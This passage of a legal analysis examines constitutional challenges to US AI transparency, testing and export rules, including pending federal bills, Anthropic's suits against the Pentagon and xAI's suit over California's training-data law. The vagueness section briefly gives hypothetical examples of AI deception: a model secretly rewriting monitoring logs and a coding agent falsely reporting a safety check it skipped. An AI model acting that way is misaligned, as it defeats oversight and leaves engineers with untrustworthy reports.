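The developer's argument is strongest against handing over the weights. Unlike a drug sample, which a regulator can analyze but can't use to supply the country, the weights would let a regulator run the whole product as often as its computers allow. The government also buys AI, so an agency holding the weights could use the model without paying for it or accepting the developer's restrictions. A law that let officials demand weights for any reason, keep them indefinitely and share them with other agencies would go well beyond finding out whether a model is safe.

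A court would probably uphold a law requiring developers to host a short round of tests before release, especially if they could object first. It would probably also allow on-site inspections with a warrant. It might well strike down a duty to hand over the weights on request, with no hearing and no limits on their use.

### What Congress is considering

OpenAI has itself proposed a policy framework centered on a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release, according to comments by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The deadline would make the search easier to defend, though the Institute points out that it also makes the requirement depend on how many staff CAISI has.

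Two bills before Congress would compel access in different ways. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would rely mainly on private inspectors. The Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to send the material directly to the government.

| | FRONTIER Act | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
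|---|---|---|
| Who must give access | Developers of frontier models with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers of any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Who gets it | A private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department | The Energy Department |
| What they can request | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems | Code, training data, weights and details of training |
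| Protection for secrets | Narrow security rules set by the developer, and an exemption from public-records requests | None |
| Penalty for refusing | Up to $1 million a day | At least $1 million a day, and a ban on deploying the system |
| Procedure for objecting first | None | None |

The FRONTIER Act also requires a yearly audit of smaller developers, those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. This audit resembles the Illinois audit, including in the security rules a developer can impose on its auditors.

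The verifiers for the largest developers would have closer ties to the government than the Illinois auditors do. Commerce would license them and, at least every six months, receive their unredacted reports at the same time as the developer. It could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident. A court would therefore be more likely to treat a verifier as a government agent.

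The bill doesn't define the "systems" that verifiers can request, but access to them probably includes prompting an unreleased model and perhaps examining its weights on site. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes verifiers' access as available "at any time", but the bill's wording is "timely access upon request". A judge would follow the bill, which leaves a little more room to negotiate.

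The FRONTIER Act does not directly give officials the model or its weights. However, Commerce and the Attorney General could request the verifier's unredacted report and its "supporting materials". The Act doesn't define that term either, but it would naturally include test records. If a verifier had kept a copy of the weights, officials might claim that too, so a developer would be wise to use its security rules to prevent copying.

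The bill penalizes a developer for turning away a verifier, but not for refusing to give officials the supporting materials. The penalty for turning away a verifier grows every day, and the developer cannot get a ruling on the request first. By the time the Attorney General sued, the developer could owe tens of millions of dollars, which is the problem Judge Higginson identified in the Texas case. To get the supporting materials, the Attorney General would have to seek an injunction, so a judge could hear the developer's objections before any punishment. This difference makes the officials' own access easier to defend than the verifiers'.

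The Attorney General's role may also cause trouble because nothing in the verification section stops the Justice Department from using the materials to prosecute a developer. If it did so routinely, a developer could cite *Ferguson* and argue that the safety need was no longer distinct from law enforcement. Congress could remove most of this risk by restricting how prosecutors use what verifiers find.

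The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is much more vulnerable to a Fourth Amendment challenge. It expressly covers weights, and a developer would have to provide them "on request" or stop deploying its system. The bill requires no warrant or hearing, doesn't limit who may see the weights, and doesn't require the Energy Department to delete them when the program ends after seven years. Like the hotel operators in *Patel* who objected to handing over their registers, a developer could contest a request only by refusing it and risking punishment.

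The government could point out that the program's stated purpose is to give Congress test data, which is distinct from law enforcement. The bill would also limit officials to demanding materials "necessary to carry out the program", so a developer could argue that they don't need its weights if hosted tests would work. A court might uphold the law by reading a right to object into it. But the bill also tells the department to develop options for managing superintelligence that include "potential nationalization", and a developer would quote that phrase to show that the government wanted more than test results.

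Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in leaked form on October 16, 2026, would give the government less power than either. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the bill requires outside evaluators to assess companies' models but lets the evaluators certify themselves. To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department. That is a strong safeguard, but it doesn't cover examining a model.

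Hashim's account doesn't cover how much access the evaluators would get. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says only that governments and industry should make sure qualified evaluators have "sufficient access to frontier models". Evaluators that need no license and answer to no agency would be harder to call government agents than the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, so a search claim against them would probably be weaker. Critics dislike this lack of oversight because companies could choose the least demanding evaluator.

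None of the three appears close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23 and was pending there in September (LegiScan (2026), *FRONTIER Act*). One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had been pressing for a committee session that month and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley (2026), *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). No AI bill that cleared a committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

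Hawley and Blumenthal asked Senate leaders for a vote in September, after AI agents had broken into public websites. They wrote, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The Senate does not appear to have voted. Anthropic has promised to revise its draft bill (Stanciuc, 2026, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*), and no member of Congress appears to have introduced it.

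Another proposal may have better prospects. In September, Semafor reported that Democrat Amy Klobuchar was working on a safety bill with Republican Ted Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, but the text was not public. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to start again in the next one.

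## What due-process claims could a developer bring?

Due process limits how officials can act against a developer and bars them from punishing someone for breaking a rule that is too unclear, whereas the Fourth Amendment limits how they get information.

Neither procedural nor substantive due process would help a developer much against a general duty to report. A developer would have a better claim against an unexplained order taking a particular model off the market. Even if it won, the developer would usually get only an explanation and a chance to reply, and officials could then make the same decision again.

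### General duties and decisions about one company

Two disputes over Denver taxes show why reporting duties are hard to challenge. The city charged landowners for paving a street, based on how much each benefited. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the landowners were entitled to a hearing. Colorado officials later raised the value of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Court held that owners had no right to a hearing on a decision that affected everyone alike.

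The frontier laws resemble the second case. They cover only a handful of companies, but legislators defined those companies by computing power and revenue, not by judging any one developer's conduct. A developer therefore can't object that it had no hearing before the duties took effect.

Penalties single out a company, but state attorneys general have to sue to collect most of them, so a judge hears the developer before it pays. That will normally satisfy procedural due process, even if the hearing comes too late to count as precompliance review under the Fourth Amendment.

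Extreme penalties are an exception. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), Minnesota had cut railroad rates and threatened violators with enormous fines and prison. The Supreme Court held that penalties severe enough to deter a company from challenging a law in court violate due process. The state penalties, mostly capped at $1 million for a first violation, are probably too small to deter a company with over $500 million in revenue. The proposed FRONTIER Act's penalty of $1 million a day comes much closer to being severe enough, because the total would keep growing while the developer waited for a ruling.

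### Does a developer have anything to protect?

A developer challenging a decision about itself must first show that officials took away a liberty or property interest. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, confirmed in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026) that companies can bring such claims.

The main obstacle to a due-process claim over an unreleased model is *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972). David Roth taught at a Wisconsin state university on a one-year contract, which the university declined to renew, giving no reason. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing because he only hoped to keep the job and had no "legitimate claim of entitlement" to it. Mark and Scher conclude that courts are unlikely to find a protected interest in a model that doesn't exist yet, although money already spent on designing it could support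 an expectation. They advise lawmakers to define when an entitlement begins and to make licenses expire unless renewed, so that developers don't acquire permanent ones.

Whether a developer was entitled to approval would depend largely on the wording of the approval law. If Congress required an agency to approve every model that passed certain tests, a developer whose model passed would be entitled to approval. If the agency could refuse at its discretion, the developer, like Roth, would have no such entitlement. Without an approval law, developers are free to release models, but that freedom probably isn't property. In *College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid* (1999), the Supreme Court distinguished a business's assets, which are property, from the activity of doing business, which isn't.

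A developer has more to protect once it has released a model, because it has customers, contracts and goodwill. It may also depend on government permission to operate. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia suspended the licenses of uninsured drivers after accidents without first considering whether they might be at fault. The Supreme Court held that drivers were entitled to a hearing on that question before losing their licenses. A developer could cite *Bell* if New York or Illinois canceled the registration it needs to operate there.

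Export controls are harder to fit into this pattern. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea, the Supreme Court said that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. The government would cite that against any developer challenging an export order. Anthropic could have answered that the June 12 order covered foreigners inside the United States, including its own staff, and caused it to lose its American customers too. The government would have replied that the order didn't restrict Americans, and that Anthropic lost them because it couldn't tell which customers were American.

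Trade secrets are the easiest protected interest for a developer to establish. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets recognized by state law are property. Because disclosure can't be undone, a developer has a good argument that it should be heard before an agency publishes the confidential report it submitted. Federal agencies already usually have to notify companies before releasing their confidential business information under the Freedom of Information Act.

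A developer can also bring a "stigma-plus" claim if the government has damaged its reputation and taken away a legal right as well. The rule comes from a Wisconsin case in which a police chief posted notices in liquor stores forbidding sales to a particular woman. For a company, the lost right is often the right to compete for government contracts. According to Garcia, the company need not name any contract it wanted.

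### What process is due

If a developer has a protected interest, the court decides what procedure the developer should have received. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh three things: how important the private interest is; how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake and how much extra safeguards would help; and how much those safeguards would burden the government. In that case, the government had stopped Eldridge's disability benefits. The Supreme Court ruled against him because he could respond in writing before the benefits stopped and get a full hearing afterwards, which it thought was enough for a decision based mainly on medical reports.

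The hearing normally comes before the government acts, but in an emergency it can come later. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), inspectors wanted to destroy 47 barrels of poultry they considered rotten, and the Court let them do so without a prior hearing. Mark and Scher argue that dangerous AI is a far greater threat than bad food, so courts would probably let officials withdraw a license before a hearing in a real emergency. That seems right, but the poultry's owner could sue for its value if the inspectors were wrong. A developer would find it very hard to recover lost sales from the federal government, so it is more important to avoid mistakes beforehand.

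A company keeps its right to notice even when the government acts on national security grounds. In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four companies planning wind farms in Oregon, near restricted Navy airspace. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them under the part of the Defense Production Act that covers foreign investment. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls was entitled to know what officials planned to do, see the unclassified evidence they relied on, and try to rebut it. Ralls had met with officials and answered their questions, but that wasn't enough because Ralls didn't know which facts it had to dispute.

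The government didn't have to show Ralls any classified evidence, and the President could still order the sale after giving Ralls a chance to respond.

The D.C. Circuit applied *Ralls* again on August 18, 2026, in the *Hesai* case. Hesai makes laser sensors for cars, and the Pentagon had put it on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which made it ineligible for some federal contracts and funding. The government argued that advance notice would have let companies hide their ties to China. Judge Garcia replied that officials needed a specific reason to think Hesai would do this, and had none. Hesai was publicly traded and already on the list when the Pentagon decided to list it again. He also refused to treat the lack of notice as harmless, even though Hesai hadn't shown that its evidence would have changed the result.

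### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Two courts reached different results on whether the Pentagon had given Anthropic enough process. The company had refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that military contractors could no longer do business with it. The Pentagon formally made the designation in early March under two statutes. Challenges to designations under one of those statutes go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

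Judge Rita Lin decided the first of these claims on August 27, in the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). She found a stigma-plus interest because officials had called Anthropic an adversary and barred it from federal work. She didn't decide whether Anthropic also had a property interest. Under *Mathews*, she gave most weight to the risk of error. A four-page Pentagon memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company couldn't reach a model after the Pentagon had installed it. Anthropic could have explained this if asked.

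Lin saw no urgency either, because the Pentagon tested new versions itself and chose when to install them. Without that urgency, a chance to ask for reconsideration afterwards wasn't enough. She accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but wrote that the "empty invocation" of national security was "not a blank check" to punish critics.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas held that officials had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair chance to object. The statute lets officials delay notice for an urgent national security interest. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic learned of the decision on March 4 and received the supporting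 material on March 19. Hegseth refused to reconsider on June 3. The majority thought the need to move quickly justified this sequence.

Katsas was also more willing to trust officials' judgment. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, quotes him in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) as calling for "more deference" when a question involves national security assessments. The dissent, by Judge Karen Henderson, concerned only the meaning of "supply chain risk", so no judge on the panel wrote in favor of Anthropic's due-process claim.

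The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Both courts accepted that an emergency can postpone a hearing, but they disagreed about whether the Pentagon faced an emergency. Lin was also reviewing the broader February orders, which had given Anthropic no way to object within the government. Katsas's ruling is harder to reconcile with *Hesai*, in which the same court had just required specific reasons for delaying notice. Bot Mutiny reports that he treated any breach of the statute's notice rule as harmless because Anthropic had since objected and lost. If courts generally accept that reasoning, officials can fix a missing hearing by holding one later and confirming their decision.

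On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that the case was still open in mid-November, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the petition since. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling is the law in Washington until it does.

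### The June 12 export order

Anthropic did not sue over the order that made it withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the *Mathews* factors show how a court might analyze a due-process challenge to such an order.

Anthropic's interest was substantial because it lost the use of its two newest models, one of which was on general sale, while its competitors could keep selling theirs. The order lasted only 18 days, which counts in the government's favor, though Anthropic couldn't recover the lost sales.

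The procedure also created a considerable risk of error. The letter didn't explain the threat, and if Anthropic was right that other models could write the same attack code, officials may have misjudged what made Fable unusual. Officials would answer that they had spent hours discussing the problem with the company that Friday. *Ralls* suggests those talks were enough only if Anthropic learned the facts officials were relying on. Anthropic apparently knew about the jailbreak, but perhaps not why officials thought foreign intelligence services could exploit it.

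The government had a better case for urgency than the Pentagon did. Anybody could use Fable, so if the jailbreak was as dangerous as officials believed, each day of delay gave attackers more time. A public warning could also have encouraged people to try the jailbreak before the model went offline. But officials could have sent Anthropic a confidential page of reasons without much delay, since they had already spent most of the day in talks.

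A court would probably excuse the lack of a hearing before the order, but it would be less likely to excuse weeks of silence afterwards. Katsas relied on the Pentagon having given Anthropic its reasons and supporting material within about two weeks, so even his ruling wouldn't help Commerce if it kept a model offline for months without explaining why. Commerce might point out that a company can apply for an export license or appeal within the department, but neither is much use to a company that doesn't know what officials are worried about.

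The order has ended, which is another obstacle for a developer suing now. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man's lawsuit over the No Fly List continue after the FBI had removed him, because the government hadn't shown that it wouldn't put him back. Anthropic could make the same argument, since Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls.

### Can a court review an export order?

A company can usually ask a court to overturn a federal agency's decision as arbitrary or badly explained, under the Administrative Procedure Act. Lin relied on that law as well as the Constitution when she ruled for Anthropic. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts export decisions from that law, so a developer can't win simply by showing that Commerce ignored evidence or gave weak reasons.

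The export law probably doesn't bar constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had fired an employee after he disclosed that he was gay, under a statute that left firing to the director's judgment. The Supreme Court held that he couldn't challenge the firing under the Administrative Procedure Act but could still argue that it was unconstitutional, because Congress must speak clearly to keep such claims out of court. The export law exempts officials from the Administrative Procedure Act and doesn't mention constitutional claims. *Ralls* is even more helpful to a developer. The law in that case barred all review of the President's action, but the D.C. Circuit still heard the due-process claim because Ralls challenged the procedure, not the President's judgment.

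A developer could also argue that Commerce had no power to issue the order. The D.C. Circuit allows that argument but makes it very hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged the export restrictions Commerce had placed on it. The court refused to block them because the Administrative Procedure Act didn't apply, so the company had to show a clear and extreme violation of the statute. A developer would have a better argument than Esquel did if Commerce used its power over exports to keep a model from Americans. The government would again say that the order applied only to foreigners.

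### Vagueness

Vagueness is the only due-process claim a developer can use to challenge a reporting duty directly, because it concerns how legislators wrote the rule. A law can be too vague because it leaves people unsure what it requires or because it lets officials enforce it however they like.

Courts tolerate more vagueness in laws that regulate business. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a town required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. A shop that sold pipes and rolling papers argued that it couldn't tell which items the ordinance covered. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance, reasoning that businesses can study the rules that apply to them and ask officials for clarification, and that the consequences of a mistake are less severe when the penalty is civil. This reasoning applies better to frontier developers than it did to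 the shop, because they have large legal departments. Courts are stricter when a law carries criminal penalties or restricts speech.

Much of the definition of catastrophic risk is precise because it sets numerical thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage. "Foreseeable" and "materially contribute" are less clear, but judges have applied such words for generations. The definition's main gap is that it sets no minimum probability for the harm, so one developer might ignore a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic that another treats as its most important risk.

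That gap probably doesn't invalidate the laws, because they require a developer to explain how it assesses catastrophic risks rather than punish it for creating one. Each developer can choose its own threshold and publish it. A developer that made a reasonable estimate in good faith also has a defense if the state later calls its statements misleading.

The definition of a critical safety incident is more open to a vagueness challenge, because a developer that misreads it may miss a deadline measured in hours. Incidents that involve actual harm are fairly easy to recognize, but deception by a model is harder to judge. Secretly rewriting monitoring logs clearly counts. But if a coding agent reports running a safety check that it skipped, engineers could reasonably disagree about whether that was deception or a mistake, and whether one false report shows a materially higher catastrophic risk,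 as the definition requires.

A facial challenge would probably still fail, since the definition has clear applications. A developer can also report a doubtful event in about a page, which is much less of a burden than a penalty. If a state sued over an event that sensible engineers had classified differently, the developer would have a respectable defense that the law gave it no fair warning. A judge might avoid the constitutional question by interpreting the definition narrowly.

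Companies sometimes win by arguing that they lacked fair notice. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Federal Communications Commission began treating single swear words and brief nudity on television as indecent, then applied the new policy to earlier broadcasts. The Supreme Court set aside the Commission's decisions because the broadcasters had no notice of the policy when they aired the programs. A developer could cite *Fox* if New York's office reinterpreted "deception" and then sought penalties for earlier incidents.

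Refusing to report can be a crime under the Defense Production Act, so a court would judge an unclear question more strictly. But the Act punishes only willful violations, which protects a developer that honestly misunderstands a question.

### Can an unpublished framework bind anyone?

Most developers can't read the federal testing framework, which makes it an extreme case of unclear rules. They have no vagueness claim while the framework is voluntary, because it imposes no requirements they could violate. If officials tried to penalize a developer for ignoring it, the developer would have a strong constitutional defense. It could also cite the Freedom of Information Act, which bars an agency from using a rule against someone if the agency should have published the rule in the Federal Register and didn't. That protection doesn't cover people who actually knew of the rule in time, and it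 probably doesn't extend to properly classified material.

Officials are more likely to use another power, as Commerce did in June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes the export order as arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold for danger. But that isn't quite a vagueness problem, because the order specified exactly whom Anthropic had to cut off and didn't punish it for anything it had already done. Anthropic couldn't know in advance, however, which features of a model would lead to such an order.

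A developer could argue that a secret standard lets officials single out companies they dislike. The government would answer that the export statute is public, and that Congress may leave national security judgments to officials. A court would probably accept that answer for a single emergency order. If Commerce began stopping every model that failed the secret framework's tests, a developer could argue that the framework had become a binding rule that officials had to disclose to developers. A small developer would have a better claim than one whose representatives reviewed the framework at the White House in August.

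## Why have developers sued on other constitutional grounds?

No developer appears to have argued in court that an AI transparency law is an unreasonable search. The main lawsuit against such a law, *xAI v. Bonta*, relies on free speech, the taking of trade secrets, and vagueness. The most likely reason is that the law makes companies publish information, which has little to do with searching them. A free speech claim can also end a duty to publish, while a search claim often gets a company only the chance to object before complying.

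### California's training data law

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. A developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets it used to build the system. The law lists twelve topics, including where the data came from, how much there was, whether it included copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer cleaned it and why. It covers systems released since January 2022, even free ones. Unlike the frontier laws, it has no size threshold. It also sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

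xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before the law took effect. It asked for a declaration that the law is unconstitutional and a permanent injunction, according to Goodwin (2026). In January it also asked for a preliminary injunction to block enforcement against it while the case continued. By then it had posted a short disclosure as a precaution, but it feared that the state would demand more.

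xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) sets out three claims. The company says its dataset details are trade secrets, because a rival that learned its sources could go and get the same data. Publishing them would destroy their value, and the law offers no compensation. On speech, xAI objects to making statements it would rather not make. It also suspects California of trying to influence what its models say, since a legislative analysis mentioned bias in training data. Finally, it argues that the law is vague because it doesn't define "dataset" or indicate whether a summary should be 100 words or 100 pages.

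Judge Jesus Bernal denied the preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. He rejected the vagueness claim, the simplest of the three. The phrase "high-level summary" may be unclear by itself, but a list of topics follows it, and xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a company's choice not to speak as well as its choice to speak. A law that compels speech can still be valid, and its chances of surviving a challenge depend heavily on which of three standards a judge applies.

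Courts usually apply strict scrutiny when a law dictates what someone must say. The state must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which it rarely can. For commercial speech, courts apply the intermediate standard from *Central Hudson* (1980). The state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest without going further than necessary.

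The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The U.S. Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission, because an advertiser has little interest in withholding plain facts about his services. A state can therefore require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures if they reasonably relate to its purpose and aren't unduly burdensome. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that most disclosure laws survive under this standard, but that judges disagree about whether it extends beyond misleading advertisements.

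The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes Bernal's reasoning at length. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. Someone who wants medical answers, for example, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. He rejected xAI's theory about bias because the language came from a labor group that supported the bill, and nothing in the statute is meant to control a model's answers.

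Bernal was tempted to call the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the U.S. Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning under *Central Hudson*, but not a likelihood. Evidence might later show that the summaries are of little use to consumers, or that California could have required less disclosure.

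This ruling was better for developers than its result suggests, because Bernal applied a stricter test than disclosure laws have usually faced and left open the possibility that California would fail it.

### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. The leading case on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). To sell pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data. Federal law let the agency disclose some of the data to the public and use the data when considering competitors' applications.

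The Court's answer depended on the legal protections in place when Monsanto submitted each set of data. From 1972 to 1978 the statute guaranteed protection for data that a company marked as a trade secret, so violating that guarantee could be a taking. Monsanto had no such guarantee before 1972. After 1978 the statute specified how the agency could use companies' data, and Monsanto submitted its data anyway in return for permission to sell, so it had no claim. The Court also refused to block the law, because Monsanto could sue the United States for compensation.

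xAI has a reasonable argument based on timing, because it started building models in 2023, before legislators introduced AB 2013 in January 2024, and the law covers those older models too. The argument is weaker for anything xAI has developed since the law passed. However, in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court refused to treat the ordinary right to sell a product as a special benefit that the government can trade for property. xAI could argue that selling a chatbot is the same kind of ordinary right. California would answer that it may attach conditions to selling a product that could harm people, as the pesticide law did.

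xAI still has to prove that it has secrets and that the law would expose them. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's complaint about xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry". That criticism seems fair. To show why data sources matter, xAI's motion described what an imaginary developer of legal AI might collect, and it didn't identify any unusual dataset of its own. A company naturally hesitates to describe a secret in a public filing, but it can ask the judge to seal the details.

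Competitors' behavior also hurts xAI's claim. Sokhansanj notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted general summaries without suing. If California accepts summaries like those, xAI will have trouble showing that the law requires it to disclose anything valuable. MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026) reports that the state says companies need not disclose trade secrets. Even if xAI lost its case, it could hold the state to that statement.

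### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard argument on November 18, 2026. xAI asked for strict scrutiny, while California defended the summaries as factual product information. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI, and does not appear to have ruled since. Bernal has paused his own proceedings, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only the preliminary injunction, so whoever wins, the case itself can continue.

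Several groups have supported California. The Knight Institute argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that give consumers accurate product information. Another group of supporters points out that xAI has already complied without apparent harm to its business (Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, 2026).

The speech claim threatens the frontier laws most. Transformer reports that a ruling for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness could invalidate AB 2013 but would probably do less damage to other transparency laws. This makes sense because those claims depend on the details of AB 2013, while strict scrutiny under the speech claim could apply to almost any duty to publish. The same article quotes a lawyer on California's side who thinks the state will probably win.

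Recent Ninth Circuit decisions give xAI some hope. As Sokhansanj and Arnold describe, in 2024 the court applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report how they handle hate speech and misinformation. It did the same with a law that made online services report the risks their products pose to children and how they reduce those risks. But in 2019 it upheld a required warning about cell phone radiation under *Zauderer*.

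Sokhansanj and Arnold think judges may be drawing an unspoken line between laws that require a company to explain how its product works and laws that require it to criticize its product or adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. Shortly before the xAI argument, the Ninth Circuit allowed California to require reports of companies' own greenhouse gas emissions but temporarily blocked reports on climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. That result is consistent with such a line. If the court draws it here too, AB 2013 is fairly safe because the source and size of a dataset are facts, but a frontier developer's account of catastrophic risks involves much more judgment.

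The Ninth Circuit's ruling will bind federal trial judges in California and other western states, but not those in New York or Illinois.

### The suit against Colorado's AI Act

xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026. The state's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, according to PPC Land (2026). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists four grounds:

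- The Act compels speech, discriminates by content and viewpoint, and burdens users' speech.
- It regulates companies outside Colorado and burdens interstate commerce.
- Its main provisions are vague.
- It denies companies equal protection of the laws.

The Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24, and the court agreed. The Department made its own equal-protection argument, objecting that the Act requires companies to prevent unintentional differences in how their products affect people of different races and sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity.

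The suit halted enforcement before the Act's start date, which Barnes & Thornburg (2026) give as June 30. AI Law Tracker now lists the effective date as January 1, 2027. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) counts this as the first win for the department's AI Litigation Task Force, which President Trump created by executive order in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. But the court stayed enforcement without deciding whether the Act is constitutional, so other developers can't cite the stay as a ruling on any of xAI's four claims.

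xAI gained a powerful ally by choosing claims the federal government was willing to support. A developer that brought a search claim would be much less likely to get the Justice Department's support. The department spent part of 2026 defending ownership reporting requirements against such a claim, and federal agencies themselves depend on compulsory reports.

### Why nobody has pleaded a search claim

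xAI has brought a third suit, against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only First Amendment theories. None of the three suits appears to include a Fourth Amendment claim, but only the California case is mainly about transparency. The absence of search claims is therefore thin evidence of what developers' lawyers think of them.

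In the California case, the main reason is probably the form of the law. AB 2013 requires the company to write and publish a summary. Officials see only that summary and don't inspect the company's offices. By contrast, when New York and New Orleans ordered Airbnb to send them booking data, Airbnb argued that the reports were unreasonable searches, and it won in both cities.

Weak precedent must matter too, since most demands for company information pass the *Morton Salt* test, but that alone wouldn't have kept xAI from adding a search claim. Lawyers often add weak claims to strong ones, and xAI was willing to try long shots. It argued that AB 2013's exemptions for aircraft and security systems discriminated based on viewpoint, and it reserved the right to ask the Supreme Court to overrule *Penn Central* (1978), a leading case on when regulation takes property.

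A better explanation is that a search claim would have added little to the speech claim. The state has to justify the law under *Central Hudson* or strict scrutiny, but has to show much less under *Morton Salt*. To get a preliminary injunction, a company must show irreparable harm, which is "relatively easy to establish" in a First Amendment case, according to a Ninth Circuit decision that xAI quoted. Even a win under *Patel* might lead only to a new hearing procedure.

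Developers have also had few good opportunities to challenge a mandate as an unconstitutional search. New York's and Illinois's frontier laws haven't taken effect, and federal testing is officially voluntary. A demand for a developer's internal records would make a far better test case than AB 2013.

### What each claim could win

| Claim | What the developer must show | What it would usually win |
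|---|---|---|
| Compelled speech | The law makes it say something, and the state can't justify that | An injunction against the duty to speak |
| Taking of trade secrets | It has a real secret, and had good reason to expect protection | Compensation, or sometimes an injunction |
| Unreasonable search | The demand is irrelevant, too broad or unclear, or leaves no chance to object before punishment | An order that blocks or narrows the demand |
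| Vagueness | It can't tell what the law requires | An injunction until legislators or officials clarify the rule |

The takings remedy is the least predictable. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court said that judges have no reason to block a taking if the owner has an adequate way to get paid. California would argue that xAI can sue for compensation under the state constitution. xAI answers that AB 2013 provides no way to claim compensation. It also cites *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, blocked a Massachusetts law that would have exposed the ingredients of cigarettes. In either case, money would be a poor substitute for secrecy because a secret is hard to value once competitors have used it.

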